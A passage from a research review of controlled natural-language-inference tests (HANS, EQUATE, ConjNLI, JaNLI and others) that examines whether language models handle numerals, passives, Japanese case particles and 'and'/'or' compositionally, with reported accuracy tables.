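Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, repeated the test with newer encoders. BERT scored 56.8%, XLNet 63.9% and RoBERTa 64.9%. XLNet was right on 90% of the entailment pairs, which rules out a consistent "at least" reading of the numerals. RoBERTa was right on 89% of the neutral pairs. Each of these two models scored below 74% on its other two labels.

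In one pair, the premise is that Bob's new average was "more than 48", and the hypothesis is that it was 78. All three encoders labeled the pair a contradiction. The correct label is neutral, because an average above 48 could be 78 but need not be. The pair requires no arithmetic, and both readings of "78" give the same label, so the mistake is about the meaning of "more than". The encoders may have reacted to the mismatch between the two numbers and ignored "more than".

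### EQUATE: separating meaning from arithmetic

*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) combines 7,500 pairs from the stress test with four other test sets. Three contain natural text from earlier entailment contests, news articles and Reddit headlines. The fourth, AwpNLI, turns arithmetic problems into inference pairs. For example, the premise might be that Gary had 73 dollars and spent 55 on a pet snake, and the hypothesis that he has 18 dollars left.

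Ravichander and colleagues compared neural models with Q-REAS, a program they wrote to handle quantities explicitly. It finds each number and its unit, treats "fewer than 10 apples" as a range, and searches for a calculation that links the premise to the hypothesis. It can derive "I have two apples" from "I had 3 apples but gave one to my brother" by subtraction. The GPT in the table is OpenAI's 2018 model, fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

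| Test set | Pairs | What the pairs require | Most common label | GPT | BERT | Q-REAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-Quant | 166 | A mixture | 57.8% | 68.1% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| NewsNLI | 968 | A mixture | 50.7% | 72.2% | 72.8% | 61.1% |
| RedditNLI | 250 | A mixture | 58.4% | 52.4% | 49.6% | 50.8% |
| Stress test | 7,500 | Comparing numbers | 33.3% | 36.4% | 36.9% | 63.3% |
| AwpNLI | 722 | Arithmetic | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.2% | 71.5% |

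On its own, AwpNLI is a poor test of composition, because a model could interpret every word of a problem correctly and still subtract incorrectly. The stress test is more useful because it requires only comparing two numbers and interpreting the words around them. GPT and BERT did badly on both, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain their low scores on AwpNLI.

The natural pairs are harder to classify. In one, the premise is that a politician had 48% of the vote with 99.6% of precincts counted, and the hypothesis is that he fails to get 50%. Classifying this pair takes arithmetic. If precincts are about equal in size, he could reach only 48.2% even by winning every remaining vote. Another pair contrasts "Obama cuts tax rate to 28%" with "Obama wants to cut tax rate to 28%". The number is the same in both sentences, and the label depends on "wants".

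Ravichander and colleagues also tested minimal contrasts by taking entailments from NewsNLI and changing the number in the hypothesis to create contradictions. For instance, a premise with 79 deaths might be paired with a hypothesis that a crash killed 80 people. GPT's accuracy was 72.0% with the original numbers but 51.2% on the 218 altered pairs, where Q-REAS scored 98.1%. GPT had evidently relied on words other than the number for many of its correct answers.

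These labels also assume that numerals are exact, as Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge. GPT's "neutral" answers on the altered pairs account for 42.7% of its errors. If "79" meant at least 79, "neutral" would be the correct answer for a hypothesis with 80 deaths. Few readers would interpret a news report that way, but the possibility makes wrongly answering "neutral" a less serious error than wrongly answering "entailment".

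### Prompted models in 2025 and 2026

The scores above on MED, SICCK, GQNLI and EQUATE come from models trained on labelled pairs, except for those of rule-based programs and simple baselines. Most of the trained models date from 2020 or earlier. Their scores show how they went wrong but are a poor guide to current models. InstructGPT, a prompted model, still had a gap between inference directions in early 2023. It did much worse on ScoNe-NLI when a single negation reversed the inference.

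Scores by direction are hard to find for the prompted models of 2025 and 2026, so it isn't clear whether the gap persists or, if it does, whether wording or model size explains it. Researchers could test this by giving the same upward and downward pairs to models of several sizes and varying the wording of the question. The prompt would be the likely cause if the gap appeared only with certain wordings, whereas a gap that shrank with size but stayed the same across wordings would suggest a difference in the models' abilities.

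Hasan and colleagues used this kind of design for words about probability. They gave the same prompts to every model, including five families with models of several sizes, such as Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. "Must" means that something holds in all possibilities and "might" means that it holds in at least one, so they closely resemble "every" and "some". Average accuracy varied by less than four points across five ways of asking the question without negation. The question's wording may therefore matter little for quantifiers too, as long as it isn't negated, but the study didn't compare upward with downward inferences.

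There is more evidence on whether models infer "not all" from "some". Logically, "Some cookies were eaten" is true even if all of them were, but listeners often conclude that some were left. Like a numeral, "some" can be read in two ways, as "at least some" or "some but not all". In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 27B matched people's perfect score at recognising such inferences.

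Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also got perfect scores on these items without seeing the sentence with "some", the equivalent of a hypothesis-only baseline. A model could therefore pass the test from prior expectations alone. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a different concern, that a test using only "some" and "all" may overestimate a model's ability. People infer "not all" from "some" more reliably than they infer "not hot" from "warm", so success with one pair of words may not carry over to others.

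*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) also reports that reasoning before answering makes reasoning models read "some" literally. Such a model would label the pair "Some dogs ran" and "Not all dogs ran" as neutral, while a model that used the everyday reading would choose entailment. Both models could be composing the sentences correctly. The same problem would arise with "Three dogs ran" and "Two dogs ran", unless the researchers replaced "two" with "exactly two" or "at least two".

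## Controlled tests of passives, word order and case marking

In the tests of negation, quantifiers and numerals, the label depends on the meaning and scope of one small word. Passives test whether a model uses grammar to work out who did what to whom. The table pairs the premise "The actor paid the judge" with three hypotheses that use the same nouns and verb, and shows whether two faulty strategies would label them correctly. One is to answer "entailment" whenever the sentences share their main words. The other is to assume that the first noun always names the person who acted.

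| Hypothesis | Gold label | Comparing words | First noun acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor | Entailment | Right | Wrong |
| The actor was paid by the judge | Not entailment | Wrong | Wrong |
| The judge paid the actor | Not entailment | Wrong | Right |

The correct passive and the role-reversed passive contain the same words. To tell them apart, a model has to combine the order of the nouns with the form of the verb. World knowledge doesn't help, because actors and judges can pay each other. JSICK's passive tag, on which RoBERTa scored 91.1%, doesn't isolate this ability.

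### HANS: shared words as a shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces HANS, a test set designed to catch models that answer "entailment" because two sentences look alike. HANS targets three shortcuts, and the last two columns count the MultiNLI training pairs that support or contradict each one.

| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" if… | Example where it fails | Support | Contradict |
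|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | the premise contains every word of the hypothesis | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

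These counts help explain why a model would learn the shortcuts. Even the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap shortcut are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation and the hypothesis doesn't. A model could treat negation as an exception and never learn that word order matters.

HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 pairs each, and half the pairs are entailments. McCoy and colleagues chose words so that every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs. They also merged neutral and contradiction into one label, because some pairs could be read as either. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor helped the judge, although many readers would assume not.

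After training on MultiNLI, BERT scored about 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. Its scores on four of the HANS templates were very different from one another:

| Template | Example | Gold label | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, same roles | The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | Entailment | 100% |
| Passive, roles reversed | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | Not entailment | 0% |
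| Active, nouns swapped | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | Not entailment | 0% |
| Conjunction, second noun as subject | The doctors advised the presidents and the tourists → The presidents advised the tourists | Not entailment | 39% |

BERT's 100% score on correct passives does not by itself show that it can interpret passives, because it also labeled the reversed ones "entailment". Three older models also scored 0% on the reversed passives, including one that received a parse tree with each sentence.

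People found HANS harder than ordinary inference pairs, but they didn't share BERT's bias. Crowd workers averaged 75% on the entailments and 77% on the rest, and three linguists averaged 97% overall. (The crowd figures come from the 95 workers, out of 200, who got every control question right.)

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, because earlier work had found that BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects. A model needs to tell subjects from objects to do that, so BERT probably had the relevant information and hadn't learned to use it for inference.

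Later work on models' internal representations fits this explanation. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how similarly BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon represent related sentences. For example, it compared "The lawyer saved the author" with its correct passive and with "The author saved the lawyer". In all four models, similarity followed grammatical structure and not who did what to whom, whereas people's similarity ratings did reflect these roles. But some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, tracked the roles reliably in both actives and passives.

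BERT improved greatly and did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to its MultiNLI training data. It could have memorised the templates, so they repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT then scored 100% on active sentences with swapped nouns, although it had seen none in the added pairs, but it scored 0% on correct passives. The added pairs still included reversed passives, so BERT may have learned that a passive premise means "not entailment". If it had learned how passives assign roles, it should have been able to judge correct passives after seeing only reversed ones.

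### Passives made from SNLI sentences

In *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018) used a program to turn SNLI's hypotheses into passives. For example, "A woman is using a large umbrella" became "A large umbrella is being used by a woman". The passive kept the original label. If that label was entailment, the program also produced a reversed passive, "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", and labelled it a contradiction. They left out verbs such as "meet" and "kiss", because if Mara met Tom, Tom also met Mara.

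The resulting test sets have 2,325 passives and 722 reversed passives. The table shows three models' accuracy before and after training on similar examples. Decomposable Attention ignores word order by design, ESIM is a recurrent network, and GPT is the 2018 model.

| Model | Passives, before | Reversed, before | Passives, after | Reversed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 83.0% | 1.1% | 73.3% | 50.4% |
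| ESIM | 80.8% | 1.4% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT | 84.3% | 5.4% | 89.2% | 99.2% |

Before the extra training, the models labelled some reversed passives as entailed, including ones that meant umbrellas were using women. Their scores after the training may not show that they had learned the passive, because they could have labelled most of the hypotheses correctly by recognising that they were absurd. A hypothesis-only baseline with the same extra training labelled 96.0% of the reversed passives correctly.

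Kim and colleagues therefore made a second test by swapping people's names in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" is equally plausible with the names reversed, and the hypothesis-only baseline scored just 15.9% on these reversals. With training, GPT's accuracy rose from 0% to 75.4%, and ESIM's from 2.9% to 62.3%. The test has only 69 pairs, so GPT's score has a standard error of about five points. That score is still better evidence that GPT attends to roles than the 99.2%, because GPT had to use the premise.

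### Swapping case particles in Japanese

English speakers rely on word order and verb forms to tell who did what. Japanese speakers also have case particles, short words that follow a noun. The particle *ga* usually marks the subject and *o* the object, so a speaker can put the object first without changing the meaning. Yanaka and Mineshima used this freedom to make a stress test from JSICK. They took test pairs whose premises contain *ga* together with *o* (1,666 pairs), *ni* (797 pairs) or *de* (1,006 pairs), and altered each premise in three ways. Here the hypothesis is "A girl is looking at a woman":

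| Change | Premise | Meaning | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | chiisana onnanoko **ga** josei **o** mite iru | A little girl is looking at a woman | Entailment |
| Reordered | josei **o** chiisana onnanoko **ga** mite iru | A little girl is looking at a woman | Entailment |
| Particles swapped | chiisana onnanoko **o** josei **ga** mite iru | A woman is looking at a little girl | Neutral |
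| Particles deleted | chiisana onnanoko josei mite iru | Unclear | Neutral |

They tested seven encoders after training them on JSICK. JSICK's annotators labelled 900 of the altered pairs and judged whether both sentences in each pair were natural. The table gives the share of pairs that kept their original label:

| Change | Seven models | People | Pairs judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered | 92.4–98.9% | 93.3% | 97.3% |
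| Particles swapped | 92.5–99.4% | 66.7% | 23.0% |
| Particles deleted | 91.7–98.3% | 85.3% | 6.0% |

A model that keeps the same label after a particle is deleted isn't clearly making a mistake. Japanese speakers sometimes drop particles, especially next to the verb, and a reader can often guess what is missing.

Even a model that understood the particles perfectly would keep most of its labels after a swap, because most pairs are neutral both before and after. For example, if the hypothesis is about a dog in the snow, the label stays neutral whether the girl is looking at the woman or the woman at the girl. The breakdown of the models' scores implies that about 64% of the stress-test pairs have neutral gold labels. A model that changed all non-neutral labels to neutral would therefore keep about 64% of its labels.

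People's 66.7% is close to that, though partly by chance. They also changed 6.7% of the labels after reordering, which doesn't change the meaning, so some of their changes are noise. Many of the swapped sentences are also bizarre, and people may have read them as mistakes. For example, swapping the particles in "A woman is boiling shrimps" makes the shrimps boil the woman. Without people's scores for each label, we can't tell how often they followed the particles.

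The pairs that began as entailments are a much cleaner test of the models, because nearly all of these labels should change. For premises with *ga* and *o*, the models kept the following shares:

| Model | Entailments kept after reordering | Entailments kept after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese RoBERTa-large | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Japanese RoBERTa-base | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Japanese BERT-large | 89.3% | 88.4% |
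| Japanese BERT-base | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Multilingual BERT | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Japanese BERT-large changed almost as many labels when the meaning stayed the same as when the meaning changed, so its scores are little evidence of even slight sensitivity to particles. No model's two scores differ by more than 2.2 points, so a change of meaning had about as much effect as a change of style.

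#### Retraining with random labels

Yanaka and Mineshima tested whether Japanese RoBERTa-large could learn to take particles into account by adding 900 altered pairs to its training data, 300 for each kind of change. The reordered pairs kept their original labels, and the pairs with swapped or deleted particles got random ones. After this training, the model predicted the same label for 69.2% of pairs when their particles were swapped, down from 99.0%. The figure fell from 98.3% to 69.1% for deleted particles, but only from 98.9% to 97.7% for reordered premises.

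In both the reordered and the swapped premises, *o* comes before *ga*, so particle order can't explain why the model treated them so differently. It must have used some information about which noun each particle followed, even if only that shrimps are unlikely subjects for "boil".

But random labels can teach a model, at most, that its usual answer is unreliable when the particles look wrong, not what a swapped sentence means. The 69.2% is close to people's 66.7%, but a model that answered "neutral" to every suspicious premise would get a similar figure. People also reacted less to deletions than to swaps, while the retrained model's scores for the two are almost identical. Yanaka and Mineshima report how often its labels changed, but not how often the new labels were correct.

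JaNLI, a Japanese counterpart to HANS, has correct labels and plausible sentences. Yanaka and Mineshima (2021, *Assessing the Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models*) generated its 14,400 pairs from templates. In one pair, swapping the case markers *ga* and *o* turns "The rider rescued the surfer" into "The surfer rescued the rider". They tested a Japanese BERT, trained on JSICK, on pairs whose sentences contain the same words in a different order. It got 99.9% of the entailments right but only 0.1% of the non-entailments. People scored 97.8% on the non-entailments, and strange sentences can't explain the gap.

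Adding about 700 JaNLI pairs to the training data raised BERT's score on those non-entailments to 67.1%. It made no difference to passives, where BERT went from 49.6% to 49.2%, no better than a model that always gives the same answer. People scored 91.7% on passives. But only four of JaNLI's 144 templates are for passives. If the added pairs were spread evenly over the templates, BERT was trained on about 20 passives, which may have been too few.

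### Role reversal in newer models

Unlike BERT, strong prompted models can distinguish roles in simple English sentences. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), GPT-4 scored at least 94% on HANS-style lexical-overlap pairs with each of four prompts. HANS has five lexical-overlap templates for each label, so if the sample covered them evenly, a model that got every reversed passive wrong could have scored at most 80% on the non-entailments. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored between 38.7% and 93.3%, depending on the prompt and the group of pairs. HANS had been public for five years by 2024, so GPT-4 may have seen some of it in training.

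*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) used more tangled statements. In one item, Cleo kissed Alice, Alice was kissed by Mary, and Cleo and Alice were kissed by Mary. The question is whether Mary was kissed, and the expected answer is "no". GPT-4 answered 81% of such questions correctly, and a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got all of them right. People scored 85% when they could look back at the statements and 73% when they couldn't.

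Some of the errors are reasonable. Two fifths of the items ask about actions that people usually return, such as kissing and hugging, so a person or model that understands the passive may still answer wrongly by assuming that somebody kissed Mary back. People and some of the weaker models did worse on these items.

Newer models still make mistakes about roles in sentences that mislead people as well. In "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", a reader first takes the violin as the thing Jerry played, but it is the subject of "gathered". In "The senators paid in the office danced", "paid" is a passive in disguise, because the senators are the ones who received the money. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gives scores for both types:

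| Type of sentence | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that turns out to be a subject | 13.3% | 40.0% | 32.0% | 49.0% |
| Passive in disguise | 41.7% | 76.0% | 65.0% | 95.0% |

BERT scored 0% on the HANS non-entailments with disguised passives. The newer models' errors are weak evidence that they can't compose meaning, because people would do worse by the same standard.

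Experiments that shuffle all the words can give the impression that current models still ignore word order. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, measured how much of a model's above-chance performance survives such a change:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{shuffled}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}.$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $c$ is the score expected from guessing. Four open-weight models kept between 32% and 52% of their above-chance performance on shuffled MultiNLI pairs. A model that normally scores 90% and keeps half of its above-chance performance would still label about 62% of the shuffled pairs correctly, even though shuffling destroys most of the information about roles.

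Much of this success probably comes from the dataset. On Adversarial NLI, whose writers were trying to fool a model, the same four kept at most 27%. On MultiNLI, OLMo 3 32B lost 10.2 fewer points on pairs that a simple hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly than on the other pairs. Shuffling therefore mostly shows how rarely a benchmark requires word order. A HANS pair is a better test because the reversed sentence is grammatical and has a definite meaning.

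It isn't clear whether models are still insensitive to Japanese particles. Comparable scores for prompted models on the JSICK stress test or JaNLI are hard to find, and models that succeed in English may not succeed in a language that marks roles differently. JaNLI would be the better of the two for testing this, since people agree on its labels.

Success with familiar verbs also leaves open whether a model has a general rule for passives. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and small models a made-up verb, "blorked", in active sentences only. They then tested whether each could put the right nouns in the right places in a passive. The nouns made it more or less easy to guess a meaning for the verb:

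- **White things blorked red things.** No English verb works like this. People did about as well on passives as on actives, and every model did worse on passives.
- **Buildings blorked vehicles.** A few uncommon verbs fit, such as "house" and "shelter". The results were the same.
- **People blorked drinks.** Common verbs such as "drink" and "sip" fit. BERT now did as well on passives as on actives, and Llama 3.2 1B did better on passives, but GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B still did worse. Wilson and Frank didn't test people on these nouns.

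This tests systematicity almost directly, because the passive is familiar and only the verb is new. The results suggest that the successful models treated "blorked" as another verb like "drink" rather than applying a general rule for turning actives into passives.

How far this extends to larger models is uncertain. The largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters, and every model learned the verb through fine-tuning on sentences with only four nouns for each role, which may have made their behavior rigid. Wilson and Frank also excluded 38 of their 118 participants, mostly people who hadn't learned the active pattern well enough. Researchers could test a large model without fine-tuning by putting the active sentences in its prompt and having it judge the passives.

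## Controlled tests of conjunction and disjunction

"Mara speaks French and Spanish" entails "Mara speaks French". If "or" replaces "and", the entailment no longer holds, because Mara may speak only Spanish. A model that relies on word overlap, as BERT did on HANS, would answer "entailment" both times.

Under the Boolean, or truth-table, rules, "A and B" is true when both parts are true, and "A or B" is true when at least one is. These rules give the following labels:

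| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Mara speaks French and Spanish | Mara speaks French | Entailment |
| Mara speaks French | Mara speaks French and Spanish | Neutral |
| Mara speaks French or Spanish | Mara speaks French | Neutral |
| Mara speaks French | Mara speaks French or Spanish | Entailment |
| Mara does not speak French or Spanish | Mara does not speak French | Entailment |
| Mara does not speak both French and Spanish | Mara does not speak French | Neutral |

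The last two rows follow from a pair of logical laws:

$$\neg(A\lor B)=\neg A\land\neg B,\qquad \neg(A\land B)=\neg A\lor\neg B.$$

Denying "A or B" denies both parts, so a negated "or" behaves like an "and". To get all six pairs right for the right reason, a model has to combine the meaning of "and" or "or" with the scope of "not".

### English uses that break the rules

English speakers also use these words in ways that the rules don't cover. Saha and colleagues included many such non-Boolean uses in ConjNLI. The table gives shortened examples, with the label that a mechanical use of the rules would produce:

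| Use | Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Label from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" joins parts of one amount | The running time is 9 minutes and 9 seconds | The running time is 9 minutes | Contradiction | Entailment |
| "And" is part of a name | He coached at Franklin and Marshall College | He coached at Franklin College | Neutral | Entailment |
| "Or" restates the same thing | It will rise 64 stories or 711 ft | It will rise 711 ft | Entailment | Neutral |
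| "Or" separates rival dates | He began recording in 1889 or 1890 | He began recording in 1890 | Neutral | Neutral |
| "But" means "except" | Fowler wrote all but one of the songs | Fowler wrote all of the songs | Contradiction | None |

For the running time label, Saha and colleagues also took "9 minutes" to be exact, though they acknowledge that it can be a rough description of 9 minutes and 9 seconds.

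They count the "or" in "1889 or 1890" as non-Boolean because it is exclusive, meaning he began in one year or the other, not both. But the pair is neutral whether or not "or" is exclusive. Exclusivity would matter for a pair like "Mara speaks French and Spanish" and "Mara speaks French or Spanish", which is an entailment if "or" allows both and a contradiction if it doesn't.

In the premise of another pair, wildfires affected 793,880 acres, "or 36 percent of the park", and the hypothesis gives only the acreage. The pair is labeled entailment, which the rule for "or" doesn't predict, yet Saha and colleagues don't mark it as non-Boolean. Their distinction between Boolean and non-Boolean uses is therefore loose.

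### How ConjNLI was made

Saha and colleagues wanted sentences more varied than templates can provide, so they started from Wikipedia. They made the pairs in four steps:

1. They collected sentences with "and", "or", "but" or "nor", including some with several conjunctions, negations or quantifiers.
2. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, found the phrases on either side of the conjunction.
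3. They removed one of these conjuncts or replaced part of it, for example by adding one to a number or substituting another person's name. They also swapped the premise and hypothesis after a removal, so that the new hypothesis added a conjunct.
4. They checked the grammar by hand, and two experts labelled the pairs.

The experts first worked independently, with a kappa of 0.83, and then discussed their disagreements. Saha and colleagues kept only the 1,623 pairs on which both agreed, 623 for development and 1,000 for testing. "And" appears in 857 pairs, "or" or "nor" in 764 and "but" in 234, and 381 pairs have more than one conjunction.

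ConjNLI is a better test than SNLI because its conjuncts change between premise and hypothesis, while SNLI's usually stay the same. But the conjunction doesn't always affect the label. In one pair, the premise is that a programme premiered on 27 June 2016 "and airs Mon-Fri", and the hypothesis changes the premiere date to 28 June. The two would contradict each other even without the weekly schedule.

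Other labels depend on what a name refers to. Given that an actor appeared in the 1972 series *War and Peace*, the hypothesis that he appeared in a 1972 series called *War* is neutral, because he could have been in both. But the premise that a song was the lead single from the album "Here and Now" contradicts the hypothesis that it was the lead single from "Now". These labels differ because of assumptions about actors and albums, not because of the meaning of "and".

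### Scores on ConjNLI

RoBERTa did best of the models that Saha and colleagues tested. After training on MultiNLI, it scored about 87.5% on MultiNLI's development pairs but only 65.5% on ConjNLI's test pairs. BERT scored 61.4% with the same training. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 46.7%.

Larger and newer encoders hardly improved on this. In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested six encoders trained on MultiNLI, including the largest version of DeBERTa. The encoders scored between 64.5% and 66.6% on ConjNLI's development pairs, where Saha and colleagues' smaller RoBERTa had scored 64.7%. Training on MultiNLI may limit all of these models. Some of the errors may also arise because ConjNLI's labels follow different conventions from MultiNLI's.

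RoBERTa scored 81.5% on pairs with "but", 65.4% on those with "and" and 59.9% on those with "or". Saha and colleagues attribute the low score on "or" to its many interpretations. The 5.5-point gap between "and" and "or" has a standard error of about three points if the two groups are independent, so it is only suggestive.

One of the experts also classed about 34% of the development pairs as non-Boolean. RoBERTa scored 68% on the Boolean pairs and 58% on the rest. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real, although it depends on the loose distinction described above. The 68% casts more doubt on the claim that RoBERTa composes meaning, because the simple rules are supposed to work on the Boolean pairs.

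### Replacing "and" with "either … or"

Saha and colleagues then ran a much smaller test on 100 random pairs containing "and". They replaced "and" with "either … or" and changed the labels accordingly. In one pair, the premise that a man received a bachelor's degree in 1967 and a PhD in 1973 entails the hypothesis that he received the bachelor's degree in 1967. With "either … or" in the premise, the same hypothesis is neutral.

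RoBERTa got most of the original pairs right and most of the altered ones wrong. Its predicted label didn't change for a single pair.

This result is better evidence about composition than the 65.5% on the overall test. An error on that test might come from an unfamiliar album title, a disputed label or a mistake about numbers, and a correct answer might not require understanding the conjunction. The swap keeps nearly everything except the conjunction the same. RoBERTa gave the same answers after the swap, as a model that compared only the other words would, so its correct answers on the "and" pairs are not evidence that it understood "and".

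A hundred pairs are enough to make the point. If a change of conjunction altered RoBERTa's answer in a proportion $q$ of such pairs, the chance of seeing no changes in 100 would be

$$(1-q)^{100}.$$

This is about 5% when $q$ is 3%, so the true rate is unlikely to be much higher than that. A model that did change its answers would need further testing, because it might only have learned to associate "either" with "neutral".

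But an unchanged label can hide a smaller effect. Ban and colleagues looked for one in sentences such as "Mia and Lin laughed", which entails that Mia laughed. "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" does not clearly entail that Mia pushed a rock, because they may have pushed it together. They wrote 164 pairs of each kind and counted the ambiguous ones as non-entailments. All six encoders got every clear pair right, but five got every ambiguous pair wrong and the sixth got only one right.

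They then measured how the choice of verb phrase affected the odds that a model gave to "not entailment". For a sentence with "laughed" and its counterpart with "pushed a rock", the measure is

$$\log\frac{\text{odds of non-entailment with "pushed a rock"}}{\text{odds of non-entailment with "laughed"}}.$$

A model that used only word overlap would average about zero. RoBERTa-large averaged 0.78, meaning the ambiguous phrases roughly doubled the odds. Only the smallest DeBERTa showed no clear effect. Five of the encoders therefore captured some information about which verb phrases apply to each person separately, but this almost never changed their answers.

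The scores of zero also understate how well the models did. Many people would agree that Mia pushed a rock even if Lin helped her, and Ban and colleagues' annotators varied more in their judgements of the ambiguous phrases. The and-to-or swap doesn't have this problem, because "either … or" clearly leaves open which degree the man received.

### Training on rule-labelled pairs

Saha and colleagues tried to improve RoBERTa with 15,000 new training pairs, a third each for "and", "or" and "but". They made the pairs the same way as ConjNLI but labelled them with rules instead of experts. The rules made some exceptions for non-Boolean uses. For instance, removing a conjunct from a name gave "neutral", and words such as "total" and "combined" could trigger "contradiction". One of the experts checked 100 pairs and found about 70% of the labels correct.

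Training on these pairs alone undid much of RoBERTa's earlier training, and its MultiNLI score fell to about 77%. Saha and colleagues therefore mixed in an equal number of MultiNLI pairs, drawing a new sample for each pass through the data. This kept the MultiNLI score near 87% and raised the ConjNLI test score from 65.5% to 67.9%. Accuracy rose by about two points on both "and" and "or", but fell by three on sentences with several conjunctions.

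The wrong labels are one reason to expect a small gain. The rules for "or" are another:

| Change to the premise | Rule used for "and" | Rule used for "or" | Boolean rule for "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a conjunct | Entailment | Entailment | Neutral |
| Add a conjunct | Neutral | Neutral | Entailment |

Saha and colleagues chose the rules for "or" because two uses were especially common in their data. One is restatement, as in "64 stories or 711 ft". The other is a choice of options, as in "He can play as a striker or a midfielder", from which people normally conclude that he can play as a striker. The rules are reasonable for those sentences. But they gave "and" and "or" the same labels, apart from the exceptions, so few of the extra training examples required RoBERTa to distinguish the two words. Repeating the swap on the retrained model would show whether it still treated them alike.

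The same method worked almost perfectly on simpler sentences. Richardson, Hu and colleagues generated pairs about "and" from templates in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (2019). In one pair, several people including Dan have only visited Georgia, which entails that Dan didn't visit Rwanda. Saha and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 41.5% on these pairs before training on similar ones and 99.8% afterwards.

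The test sentences used new names of people and places, so RoBERTa hadn't memorised whole sentences. But it needed to learn only a few patterns, in which "and" always followed the truth table. The contrast with the two-point gain on ConjNLI suggests that mastering such patterns is weak evidence that a model can handle conjunction in ordinary text. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the template pairs had correct labels and came from the same source as their training data.

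### Prompted models and later evidence

ConjNLI scores for prompted models are hard to find, perhaps partly because developers lost interest in inference tests. Madaan and colleagues noted in 2024 that, apart from GPT-3's, no paper announcing a large language model had reported results on an inference test. The more recent evidence comes from other tasks, none of which repeat ConjNLI's replacement of "and" with "or".

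The most carefully controlled experiment is by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JustLogic*, a test of reasoning with premises assembled from random general statements. A model has to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. To find out whether "and" makes such problems harder, Chen and colleagues replaced some reasoning steps with this one:

$$p,\quad q,\quad (p\land q)\rightarrow r\quad\text{therefore}\quad r.$$

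Adding "and" makes a problem longer, and models tend to do worse on longer problems. Chen and colleagues therefore padded another version of each problem with irrelevant premises until it was as long as the version with "and". Each model answered 350 problems in each version:

| Model | Padded version | Version with "and" | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.1% | 87.1% | −2.0 |
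| DeepSeek R1 | 85.7% | 86.6% | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 70.9% | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.6% | 65.1% | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 57.4% | −2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.3% | 53.7% | −2.6 |

The average difference was −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −2.9 to +0.9. Chen and colleagues conclude that "and" changes the difficulty by about one point at most, but the interval allows for a change of almost three points, which is still small.

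That doesn't establish that the models understood "and". The premises state both $p$ and $q$, so $r$ would also follow if the rule were "if $p$ or $q$, then $r$". A model that confused the two words could still get the answer right. A better test would state only $p$, so that $r$ would follow from the rule with "or" but not from the rule with "and". Chen and colleagues also left out the inference from "A and B" to A, because it would lengthen the proof without adding what they consider an inference step.

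Shortcuts could also hide a difference. In JustLogic's main test set, a program that does no reasoning and mostly checks whether the conclusion appears among the premises scores 79.6%. If models use a similar shortcut, changing the conjunction would have little effect on their scores.

Other studies suggest that prompted models find "or" harder than "and". Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, asked models to choose among four answers that each combine two statements. For a question about where Sammy might go to find people, a correct answer with "and" would name two plausible places, while one with "or" needs only one. These are the F1 scores of three models without worked examples:

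| Model | And | Or | Neither … nor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 70.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.1 | 76.7 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.5 | 70.1 | 39.6 |

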